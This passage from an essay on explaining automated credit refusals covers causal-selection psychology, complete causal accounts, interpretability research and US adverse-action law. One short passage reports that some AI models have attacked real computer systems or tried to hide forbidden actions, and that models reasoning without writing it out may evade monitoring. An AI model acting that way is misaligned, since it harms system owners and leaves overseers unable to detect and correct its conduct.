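| Game | Number of averages | Quillien and Lucas | Icard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three urns, any two coloured balls win | 5 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Three urns, one ball of each colour wins | 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Pinball with three flippers | 8 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

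The newer model does better overall, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation is based on only five or eight averages, and the researchers tuned $s$ for both models on these same games. In the game where the older model did better, the two performed almost equally when Quillien and Lucas compared them on individual ratings. There is stronger evidence for the assumption that people stay close to what happened. Without that assumption, the newer model's correlations drop to between 0.08 and 0.30.

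Both models assume that people already know what happened and only have to choose what to mention. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 284 participants also had to infer missing facts from the evidence. They did so and showed the familiar patterns of selection, but their preferences also departed from the predictions in important ways. *Plural causes* presents evidence that people can pick out several events together, rather than just one, as the main cause. This is closer to what a lender does when it lists two or three reasons.

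### What a listener learns from one cause

If speakers choose causes in a regular way, listeners can use the choice to infer things the speaker hasn't said. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of Suzy, who has to pass tests in anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate knows that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but can't remember which. Suzy says that she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people conclude that anatomy was her weak subject.

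The researchers tested this with animations in which two balls had to get past barriers to knock a third through a gate. One barrier let balls through 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Another version had employees and a motion detector, and the abnormal cause was an employee who had orders to stay away. When participants first chose an explanation themselves, 89 per cent named the abnormal cause if both causes were necessary, but only 32 per cent did if either was sufficient.

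Participants then heard which cause a fictional observer had named and guessed a fact the researchers had hidden. In the first experiment, 154 people guessed whether the named cause was abnormal. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that it was, their average answer was 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either was sufficient. The second average is close to the midpoint of 50, so participants drew a confident conclusion only when both causes were necessary.

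In the second experiment, 143 people knew which cause was abnormal and guessed how the causes combined. Here 100 meant certainty that both were necessary. The average was 74 if the observer had named the abnormal cause and 27 if he had named the normal one. Those guesses are close to what a listener should conclude from the way speakers behave. In this experiment, 87 per cent of participants named the abnormal cause when both were necessary and 33 per cent when either was sufficient. For a listener who starts out thinking the two arrangements equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

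$$\frac{0.87}{0.87+0.33}\approx 0.73$$

as the probability that both were necessary.

These results are the best psychological argument for selection. By naming one cause, a speaker can also tell the listener what was unusual and how the causes fitted together. If Ana's lender wrote only "card utilisation", she could reasonably and correctly guess that her utilisation was unusual and that some less unusual feature of her file had also counted against her. Selected causes also helped participants in *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024) work out the rule behind the results of random draws from urns. Those given a selected cause for each result came closer to the rule than those who saw only the results or those who received other information about which draws were relevant.

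In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) turned this idea into a general theory. They describe a listener who is unsure how the world works and has a decision to make. When the speaker says "because", the listener rules out every possibility in which the named factor was not a cause. In one of their examples, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she says she was in Rome. Bob knows that a tan requires either a trip to Rome in sunny weather or some other cause, such as a tanning salon. Her answer rules out the possibilities in which Rome wasn't sunny, so Bob learns about the weather even though she didn't mention it.

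In this theory, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener make better decisions, by their own standards, than they would have made without it. Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour with a thatched roof asks why. The answer is valuable if it helps them decide whether to replace the roof. An explanation has negative value if the listener would have decided better without it. For Ana, the best answer would depend on her plans. Her utilisation is worth mentioning if she hopes to pay down the card and apply again, and the limit cut if she is considering a complaint.

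There may also be a practical reason for people's habits. Kirfel and colleagues calculated how much the chance of the outcome changes when someone forces a particular cause to happen rather than preventing it. When both balls have to get through, controlling the ball with the 20 per cent chance changes the odds by 80 percentage points, but controlling the other changes them by only 20. When either ball is enough, the figures swap. The cause people tend to name is thus the one that it would be most useful to control. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) also treats explanations as a way to show listeners where best to intervene. This would give selection a purpose beyond saving words, though the listener may be unable to control the most useful cause, just as Ana can't reverse the limit cut herself.

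All these inferences depend on the speaker. Kirfel and her co-authors assume a speaker who is knowledgeable, cooperative and using "because" in the normal way. Harding and colleagues go further and assume one who knows exactly what happened and speaks "only to be useful to the listener", though they say later work could drop both assumptions. Ana's lender certainly knows its own model, but critics of selection dispute, among other things, whether it is cooperative.

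Even an honest lender can mislead Ana if it doesn't choose causes the way people do. Suppose it correctly applies a method the CFPB commentary allows, comparing her with all applicants, and so names length of employment. She would naturally read this as she would a remark from a friend, and infer that more time in her job would have got her the loan, which isn't true.

### From simple stories to scoring models

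These experiments differ greatly from credit decisions. Most involve two to four causes, each of which either happened or didn't, and participants know how the causes combine. A scoring model may use hundreds of factors that vary by degrees, and applicants rarely know how it combines them. Icard and colleagues list larger causal structures and factors with more than two values as future work. Kirfel and colleagues excluded 27 per cent of the people they recruited for one experiment and 33 per cent for the other, mostly to make sure that the rest had understood the set-up, but a lender can't exclude applicants who misunderstand its letter.

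People also differ in how they select causes. In Kirfel's second experiment, 80 of the 143 participants switched between the abnormal and the normal cause in the expected way, but 44 named the abnormal cause every time. The way participants selected causes themselves affected how much they inferred from somebody else's choice, so two applicants could draw different conclusions from the same letter.

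A description of how people select causes does not establish how an institution should select them. Suppose lenders begin cutting limits so often that people imagine a cut in 8 out of 10 alternatives. With the original pass mark, the formula of Icard and his co-authors then gives Ana's limit cut a strength of 0.68, down from 0.96, and her income a strength of 0.88, up from 0.46. People would stop naming the cut, although she would still have been refused the loan because of it. Friends can safely leave out what everyone takes for granted, but a lender that did the same could stop mentioning a harmful practice once it had become routine.

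Miller's side has a good reply, which is that people bring their conversational habits to automated explanations too. Ana will read a lender's letter this way whether or not the lender had those habits in mind. She would read a complete list of factors the same way, and would probably pick out one or two to remember. An institution that ignores how people interpret explanations will therefore be misunderstood more often than one that takes it into account.

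That is a strong reason to anticipate what readers will infer, but it doesn't follow that the lender should select causes exactly as a friend would. If the lender has to name length of employment, for instance, it could add that more time in the job would not have been enough on its own.

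## The case for a complete causal account

After adding that more time in the job would not have been enough, the lender could say what would have been enough, how many points each factor earned and where those points came from. Supporters of a complete causal account think the lender should be able to continue until nothing is missing. They can accept that friends never explain things this way, since a friend is not usually defending their own decision.

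### Showing that the outcome was to be expected

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation of an event is an argument. Its premises state general laws and particular facts, and its conclusion is that the event occurred. Anyone who had known the premises beforehand would have had good reason to expect the event. If the event had sufficient causes, the argument should be deductive, meaning that true premises guarantee the conclusion.

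Few of the reasons a lender might give Ana pass this test. Her income doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the lender approved Ben on the same income. Her utilisation doesn't either, because the lender approved Cara with the same utilisation. The two together aren't enough either, because an applicant with Ana's points on both and full marks for everything else would pass with 104. Adding her length of employment does guarantee a refusal, because nobody with her points on those three factors can score more than 90. The shortest list of her scores that guarantees the refusal therefore has three entries, and the guarantee also depends on the pass mark and the maximum points for the other two factors.

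Most explanations that people accept state no laws and do not guarantee the outcome they explain. One defense of Hempel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* calls "the hidden structure strategy", is that a short explanation works because a full argument lies behind it. The philosopher Peter Railton developed an idea of this kind in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), which describes an "ideal explanatory text" for each event. For an event with ordinary causes, this text would include every cause, every link between causes, and the laws and mechanisms involved, at every level of detail.

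An actual explanation gives some information about that text. Suppose someone says that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium. The full text would also cover radioactivity, alpha decay and how the counter works, but the short answer gives one central feature of it. Railton thought that explanations lie on a continuum, depending on how much of the text they let a listener reconstruct. At the very bottom he accepted even useless truths, such as the statement that the text has more than a hundred words. "Card utilisation" would rank well above that, but far below the lender's whole table.

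Unlike Hempel, Railton thought people could explain even improbable chance events. In his example, a herbicide cuts a milkweed plant's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05, but the plant survives. The full explanation of its survival includes the spraying, even though it made survival less likely. A complete account of Ana's refusal would likewise include her 18 points for recent applications and her 22 for the age of her file, which both worked in her favour. A list of reasons for refusal would leave them out.

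### The computation and its history

When people ask for a complete account of a model's decision, they may mean the full computation or the full causal history. The full computation consists of the code, the weights or points table, the person's input data, and the threshold. The full causal history covers how all of those came about. For a model that learned from examples, it includes the training data, the objective (the quantity that training tried to raise or lower), the designers' choices, and the institution's policies. It also includes the events behind the person's data.

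| Part of Ana's case | Full computation | Full causal history |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | Her balance and limit, and the rule that turned them into 15 points | The lender's cut to her limit, and its reasons |
| Points available | Maximums of 40, 24, 30, 20 and 25 | The past loans and business aims behind those numbers |
| Pass mark | 100 | The meeting that chose 100 |

The limit cut appears only in the history, so a lender could disclose the whole computation and still keep it back.

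On the other hand, it is much easier to tell whether a computation is complete than whether a history is. A reviewer can run the computation again, and if the answer isn't 85, something is missing or wrong. A history can't be tested this way, because if the lender left out a meeting, the rest of its account would still make sense.

With neural networks, the organisation may know more about how the network was developed than about how it computes a decision. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms the network learns.

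### What Ana could do with the whole account

The most obvious attraction of a complete account is that its content doesn't depend on what the explainer wants. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, had a related complaint about theories that leave explanation entirely to context. Lloyd and Anderson (1993) report in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that he thought such theories could not account for objective relevance, and that he suggested Railton's ideal text might supply it. The limit cut belongs in the text about Ana's refusal if and only if it helped to cause the refusal. The lender's wish to avoid a complaint doesn't affect that, though it could well affect which part of the text the lender quotes.

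This argument is strongest for the computation, which has clear boundaries. A self-interested lender could still decide how far back to trace the history.

A complete account would also let people contest grounds that nobody had thought to mention. Suppose the lender had recorded two of Ana's details wrongly, and she should have had 22 points for length of employment and 25 for the age of her file. Her correct total would be 100, and the lender should have approved her. Correcting only her length of employment would raise her total to 97, and correcting only the age of her file would raise it to 88, so neither correction alone would change the decision. A lender that searched for the smallest single change would report income or utilisation, both of which it had recorded correctly, and Ana would not learn of the mistakes. The lender couldn't warn her about them, because it believed its own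 records. Ana knows when she started her job, so she could spot that error if she saw the entry.

Wachter and her co-authors argued that people can contest a decision without learning the model's internal logic. They are partly right in this example, because Ana could find both errors in a list of her inputs. But she would need the points table to show that correcting them should have got her the loan.

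Some wrongs affect groups and may not be apparent from the reasons given to any one person. For example, the lender might have cut limits mainly in districts where many customers had fallen behind on payments, including Ana's, although she has never missed one. She and her neighbours would all receive letters about card utilisation. The lender could truthfully add that its scoring model did not use her address, even though she was refused the loan because of where she lives. The causal history would reveal the policy. If most people in those districts belonged to one ethnic group, the policy would mainly affect that group, but discovering this would also require many other customers' records.

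The argument about groups therefore supports giving somebody access to many decisions, rather than sending each applicant a longer letter. Individual explanations can sometimes reveal such wrongs too, since the counterfactuals for individual law students showed that the network depended on race.

Finally, people can tell what a partial explanation leaves out only by comparing it with a fuller one. Railton called the ideal text a yardstick for this reason. A letter that names length of employment seems sensible until the reader sees from the points table what it left out.

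Research on neural networks gives good reason not to judge an explanation by whether it seems sensible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular methods for explaining neural networks can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

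As a statistical remedy, they want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, state how uncertain it is and test it against alternatives. Like Miller's check of swapping values between two applicants, this does not require a complete account. Such tests can show that a stated reason is false, but they are much less useful for showing that a true reason is the wrong one to mention.

### Too much, without end, and still no explanation

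An obvious objection is that hardly anyone could use the whole account. Ana's computation is short enough to read, but printing the weights of a network with ten billion of them, at 500 to a page, would take 20 million pages. Leaving out the parts that barely matter shortens the account less than one might hope. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post signed inneratom-ai (2026), reports how many neurons, the small units that make up a network, each of 23 language models had to keep active to predict text almost as well as with all of them active. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or piece of a word.

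Another problem is that the causal history never ends. Railton admitted that his ideal text would be infinite if time had no beginning or could be divided without limit, and that writing it down was out of the question.

He answered that explanations can be judged against a complete account without having to supply one. In science, he wrote, the aim is not to produce such texts but to be able to produce "arbitrary parts of them". A chemist may not care where the chemicals in the laboratory came from, but a cosmologist or a geologist will, and together they could fill in almost any part. Someone with that ability would still fit each answer to the occasion. By this standard, Ana's lender may send a short letter, provided it can answer any further question about the refusal.

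Railton's standard deals well with the problem of length but less well with the lender's interests. Scientists can look for the parts of the text that interest them, while Ana has to ask someone who may prefer not to tell her, and she may not think to ask about the limit cut. For the standard to protect her, someone with access to the records would have to look on her behalf, or the short letter would have to include enough information for her to know what to ask.

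An institution also has to decide how far back to trace the causes. One workable rule would be to trace them through the lender's own decisions and no further. This would include the limit cut and the choice of pass mark, but not the birth of Ana's grandmother. However, the rule would exclude the same limit cut if a different bank had made it, even though the effect on Ana's score would be identical. Choosing where to stop is a form of causal selection, and calling the result complete could hide this.

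The most serious objection is that a list of operations is not, by itself, an explanation. Anyone who knows Ana's total and her other four scores can deduce that utilisation earned 15 points, but her total did not cause that score. A deduction can therefore meet Hempel's demand without explaining anything. A printout of every multiplication in a neural network does list the causes in order, and it entails the output, but someone could check every line and still not know why the network refused a loan.

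Railton's ideal text is meant to contain more than that. He thought it should describe the mechanisms at work as well as the laws, though he admitted he had nothing very definite to say about what describing a mechanism involves. The gap hardly matters for Ana's table, because each line has an obvious meaning, but somebody has to work out what the numbers in a neural network mean.

### How far complete accounts of neural networks have got

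Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to do this, has come close to full understanding only of tiny models. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) that Jacob Hilton and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, have studied. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, but did not succeed. The small network that Wachter and her colleagues used for law students' grades was more than twice that size, and any commercial language model is vastly larger.

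Hilton partly blames confusion about what "full understanding" means, and his group proposes a precise test. Researchers estimate a model's accuracy by reasoning from its structure rather than running it on examples. They then add up, in bits, how surprising the model's actual accuracy remains and how surprising any coincidences they relied on were. They count the model as fully understood if the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. This tests whether people understand a model's overall performance, and explaining a particular refusal would be a further task.

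Large laboratories have meanwhile turned to more limited aims. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had described the goal as something like an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

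A complete account had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives more pressing reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may become a less reliable way to catch trouble. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has had to investigate why. Such investigations need prompt answers about individual incidents. Google DeepMind's team also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

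In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers were wrong to take the evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. He considers the positive and negative activity of each neuron separately, and calls each a pole. From preliminary checks of one language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also reports that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

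Hilton was unconvinced, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of press coverage. His figure and the earlier one contradict each other less than they seem to, because knowing what a neuron responds to is different from knowing how millions of neurons jointly produce an answer. A complete causal account needs both kinds of knowledge, and *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers the importance of combinations of neurons an open question.

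If Ana's lender replaced its table with a large neural network, it could still save every number in the computation. But by Railton's standard it would not completely understand its own refusals, because it could not fill in some parts of the explanation. A lender that wanted to meet the standard would do better to keep the table. The limit cut is much easier to explain under either system, since the lender only has to look up its own records.

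## The case for a fixed rule: principal reasons in United States credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1977, but the law has never required a complete account. A lender only has to name the factors that counted most against the applicant. Supporters of this approach accept that a useful explanation is selective and that lenders have an interest in what they select, so they want to leave less of the selection to lenders. Congress and a regulator decide what counts as a reason without knowing who the applicant will be, and a court can later check whether the lender complied.

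### Where the right to reasons came from

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. They also gave refused applicants the right, from March 1977, to a statement of the specific reasons. A lender that broke the rules had to compensate the applicant, and a court could add up to $10,000 in punitive damages to an individual claim.

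In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit quoted the Senate report on the amendments, which gave two main purposes. One was to prevent discrimination, since lenders who know they must explain a decision are less likely to make a discriminatory one. The other was to teach applicants why their credit standing fell short, for example because they had recently changed jobs or already owed too much. The senators added that an applicant who saw the reasons could correct a lender's mistake.

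The letters could deter lenders even if most applicants threw them away, as long as lenders expected somebody to read a few closely. But they educate only the applicants who read them. A letter can therefore serve one purpose and fail the other. If Ana's lender gives "card utilisation" as a reason, she learns something useful about her finances, but the lender has no reason to reconsider cutting people's limits.

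### What a lender may write

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the CFPB now administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the principal ones. According to the official commentary, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The commentary also requires the lender to give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

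These rules exclude several true replies that Ana's lender could have sent. It can't just write that she scored 85 and needed 100, because under Regulation B failing to reach the qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The lender's internal standards are not sufficient either, so it can't simply cite its pass mark or the number of points its table allows for income. A list of all five scores wouldn't show which were the principal reasons. That leaves income, length of employment and card utilisation as the reasons the lender can give.

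The lender can state these reasons very briefly. It need not describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so "length of employment" is enough. That phrase is on the checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a collection of sample letters. Ana can easily guess that her time in the job was too short. "Card utilisation" is harder to interpret, because someone new to the term may not know whether lenders prefer a high figure or a low one. Telling her that 15 more points for income would have got her the loan would be much more than Regulation B requires.

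When a lender uses a scoring model and then has a person review the application, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If Ana had scored 100 and a loan officer had then refused her, the letter would have to give the officer's reasons, not her points for utilisation. If her score had fallen in a range between passing and failing and the officer had then refused her, the letter would need reasons from both stages.

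The commentary is less clear about how many reasons to give. It advises against giving more than four but also forbids omitting a principal reason, so a lender with six principal reasons would have to list all six despite the advice. The lender can easily avoid this conflict by calling fewer of them principal, since section 1002.9 sets no threshold for what counts as principal.

### A vague reason in court

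Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old with two sales jobs and an income of about $4,000 a month, applied in 1980 to borrow $12,000 towards a BMW. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), a finance company, refused. Its credit supervisor thought that Fischl's credit history was too short, and found no record of him keeping up monthly payments as large as the car would require. GMAC's form letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". GMAC also marked the letter's section on outside sources as inapplicable, although it had used a credit report. That report wrongly listed one of Fischl's current jobs as a past one, and a Sears account in good standing as a credit inquiry.

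GMAC won at trial because its wording resembled an item on the official checklist, but the Fifth Circuit reversed. Several factors had contributed to the refusal, so the judges considered the stated reason "misleading, or at best excessively vague". A GMAC employee had admitted that the phrase could cover many things. The phrase did not let Fischl improve his application, correct wrong information or guard against discrimination. He had already borrowed the $12,000 from a local bank at a lower rate when he telephoned GMAC and was given better reasons, but the court held that these did not make up for the letter.

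GMAC's statement was arguably true, since Fischl's references did fall short of what it wanted. The court judged the letter by what a reader could do with it, and so applied the law to true but poorly chosen reasons as well as false ones. This gives a legal rule an advantage over relying on lenders to follow good conversational habits.

Federal officials had taken a similar position in 1979, when the Justice Department obtained a court order, with the retailer Montgomery Ward's consent, that barred it from citing "insufficient credit references" without stating in what respect they were insufficient. This requirement is not easy to reconcile with the permission to leave out how or why a factor counted. In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), heard by a federal district court in Missouri, an applicant complained that she could not tell from the reason "type of credit reference" that she had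 scored badly because she had no major bank card or petrol card. The judge acknowledged that the Fischl decision supported her. A Georgia court had ruled that "type of bank references" was not specific enough, but the judge found that ruling unhelpful because it contained no analysis.

### Two methods applied to Ana

A lender that describes every factor clearly still has to decide which ones to list. The table applies the two methods in the CFPB's commentary to Ana. The pass-mark comparison compares her with people at or slightly above the minimum score, and the all-applicants comparison compares her with everyone who applied.

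| Factor | Ana's points | Compared with people at or just above the pass mark | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 8 below | 4 below |
| Length of employment | 10 | 4 below | 10 below |
| Card utilisation | 15 | 10 below | 6 below |
| Recent applications | 18 | 1 above | 3 above |
| Age of credit file | 22 | 4 above | 6 above |

Utilisation is the top reason under the pass-mark comparison, and length of employment is the top reason under the all-applicants comparison. A letter based on the all-applicants comparison would list length of employment first, even though full marks on that factor alone could not have reversed the refusal.

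If the lender lists three reasons, both methods give the same three, so the choice between them hardly matters. If it lists two, the pass-mark comparison gives utilisation and income, while the all-applicants comparison gives employment and utilisation. The second list omits income, even though a better income score alone would have been enough for approval. The choice of method matters more as the list gets shorter, and the commentary encourages short lists.

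Each method supplies the foil that most applicants don't name. The pass-mark comparison better answers the question Ana is likely to have. Everyone in that comparison group got a loan, so the gaps show where she differed from approved applicants. The all-applicants group includes people the lender refused, and its average total of 96 is a failing score.

The all-applicants comparison better shows what is unusual about her file, and people tend to look for unusual causes. It also fits one of the sample letters in the CFPB's appendix, which lists the reasons the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants".

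But an average can hide a harm that has become common. Suppose the lender cut so many limits that the average utilisation score among all applicants fell from 21 to 16. Ana's gap would shrink from 6 points to 1, and utilisation would drop from second place to third, although its effect on her total would be the same. The commentary allows lenders to calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, so utilisation would stay in second place only if the lender used averages from before the cuts.

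The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. A lender might measure each factor against the maximum available, which would put Ana 20 points short on income, 15 on utilisation and 14 on employment. These are the same three factors in a new order, so the lender could argue that the results are similar enough. If that argument succeeded, any of the three could come first, depending on the method the lender chose.

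### The limit cut needs a separate letter

The reasons for a decision based on a scoring system must relate only to the factors the system scores, so neither comparison reveals the cut to Ana's credit limit. A lender that wrote "card utilisation" without mentioning the cut could comply fully.

Ana may still have had a right to an explanation when the lender cut her credit limit. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, an adverse action includes "a change in the terms of an existing credit arrangement", and Regulation B gives the lender 30 days to send a notice after an adverse action on an existing account. In the version that the Fifth Circuit quoted in 1983, an exception covered unfavourable changes that affect "all or a substantial portion" of a class of accounts. So the lender would probably have had to send Ana a notice two months before she applied for the loan if it had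 singled her out, but not if it had cut the limits of all similar cardholders.

At best, then, Ana would have two letters, one about the cut and one about the refusal, and would have to work out for herself that the first event led to the second, because Regulation B deals with one decision at a time. A modest amendment could require a lender to mention its own earlier adverse action whenever that action worsened a factor the lender lists as a principal reason. The lender would only have to check its own records, not trace the causes any further back.

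### The other list on the notice

Applicants may also receive a list of "key factors" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the records that credit agencies keep. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports* requires a lender that bases a refusal even partly on a credit report to notify the applicant and disclose any credit score it used. Congress added the duty to disclose the score in 2010 (Federal Register, 2011), and regulators then added space for the score to the model letters.

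The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines key factors as the elements that lowered the person's score, "listed in the order of their importance based on their effect". The list is limited to four factors, but it must include the number of recent inquiries if that lowered the score, even as a fifth. These rules are stricter than Regulation B's, which fix neither the order nor the number. But the definition does not specify whether a factor's effect should be measured against the average, the maximum or some other value.

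Principal reasons explain the lender's decision and key factors explain a credit score, so the commentary warns lenders that a list of key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons. If Ana's lender had also used a score from a credit agency, she might have received two lists on the same form, one headed by utilisation and the other by length of employment. Both could be correct, but she might well think one was a mistake.

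A person's credit file is better than either list for finding errors, and the Act requires a credit agency to disclose all the information in it on request, along with most of its sources. An applicant refused credit based on the agency's report can get a free copy of the file by asking within 60 days, and can dispute anything inaccurate. Suppose, as before, that Ana had lost 12 points for length of employment and 3 for the age of her credit file because of wrong records. The letter might mention employment, but never the age of the file, because her score on that was above both averages. She could find that second mistake in her file if the agency had made it, but not if the lender had made it when copying the data.

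### When the model has no points table

The two comparisons are easy to apply to Ana because each of her factors has its own score. Many machine-learning models combine factors in ways that leave no separate score to compare with an average. Lenders that use these models need another method, and it is hard to tell whether its results are "substantially similar" to those of the two comparisons when nobody can carry out the comparisons themselves.

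The CFPB used to take the position that using "complex algorithms" did not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. It told companies this in Circular 2022-03, as the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* recounts. In Circular 2023-03, it added that such lenders could not rely on the sample checklist when the items on it did not specifically and accurately identify their reasons.

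The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, but they had only interpreted the law, and neither the 1976 amendments nor Regulation B makes an exception for complicated models. In its appendix, the CFPB still warns that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest item on the checklist if that is not the factor it actually used. The Federal Reserve Board, which was then in charge of Regulation B, had given the same warning by 1983. Lenders did lose an up-to-date statement that the CFPB meant to apply these rules to machine learning, and some may conclude that the CFPB is now less likely to check.

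The strongest argument for a fixed rule is that the duty to give reasons also limits which models a lender can use. A lender that cannot identify the principal reasons for a refusal cannot lawfully refuse credit, so it must find a way to identify them or choose a simpler model. This puts the burden of complexity on the company that benefits from it. But the rule has this effect only if someone can detect a wrong reason, and an applicant who reads "length of employment" cannot check whether the model gave it any weight.

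Bank examiners are better placed to check. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining how banks use AI. The federal government now calls AI "super intelligence." Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework covers credit decisions but sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

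The campaign group Better Markets complained that the framework does not address the risk of AI models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The 1976 amendments already give consumers a right to the explanation. The audits would add more, because an auditor with access to the model could test whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

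### Preventing discrimination without the effects test

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender had not intended the harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no other practice could meet equally well with less harm.

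The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, arguing that the wording of the Act does not support it. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that courts, regulators and Congress had accepted the test for 50 years. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. The agency had already changed its practice. In its spring 2026 report to Congress, it said it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

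The new rule does not change the requirements for adverse action notices, but it makes their shortcomings matter more. If Ana's lender had cut credit limits mainly in districts where most people belonged to one ethnic group, the letters would not show it. Under the old Regulation B, statistics on many customers could have supported a discrimination claim. Now Ana and her neighbours would need evidence that the lender intended to disadvantage the group, unless they could use another law, such as a state ban on discrimination in lending.

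A denial letter is poor evidence of the lender's intent. "Length of employment" would read the same whether the lender used that factor because it predicts repayment or because it screens out a particular group. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the employment and rent records lenders use can serve as proxies in unfair lending, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. When the CFPB first proposed to drop the effects test, consumer and privacy groups pointed out that lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) explains that analyzing lending outcomes may then be the only available check. The senators of 1976 described the duty to give reasons as an addition to the ban on discrimination, and it is a poor substitute for the other ways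 of enforcing that ban.

### How much choice the lender keeps

The fixed rule prohibits some of the worst explanations a lender could give. Ana's lender can't give only her total score as the reason, cite a factor it didn't use or leave out a principal reason because it is embarrassing. If it does, she can sue. The 1976 amendments also provide that nothing in the Act prevents an applicant from obtaining the lender's standards through discovery, the procedure that lets each side in a lawsuit demand documents from the other.

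Together, these laws come closer to Railton's standard than the short letter suggests. That standard requires an explainer to be able to supply any part of the full account on request. An applicant can get the principal reasons from the lender, the whole file from the credit agency, and possibly the points table through a court. But few people will sue over a letter that looks reasonable, and Ana's would look reasonable under either comparison.

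The lender still chooses the comparison group, the date of the averages, the number of reasons and much of the wording. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan's worry about the power to decide what to disclose applies to all of these choices. Much of this freedom serves no obvious purpose. The CFPB could require every lender to use the pass-mark comparison, or at least to choose one method in advance and state it in the letter. That would make it harder for lenders to pick whichever true reason suits them, without requiring a longer list of reasons.

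A better method would not guarantee that applicants understand the result. The Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1979) included a consumer awareness survey, but applicants who know about their right to reasons still have to make sense of the letter. In 1980 a legal commentator, whom the Fifth Circuit later quoted, reported that refused applicants had severely criticised the reason "insufficient credit references" because it did not tell them how to meet the lender's requirements. Fischl acted on his letter by getting his credit report the same day and then telephoning GMAC, but he had to do this to learn the specific reasons that the letter should have given him.

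## The case for different explanations for different audiences

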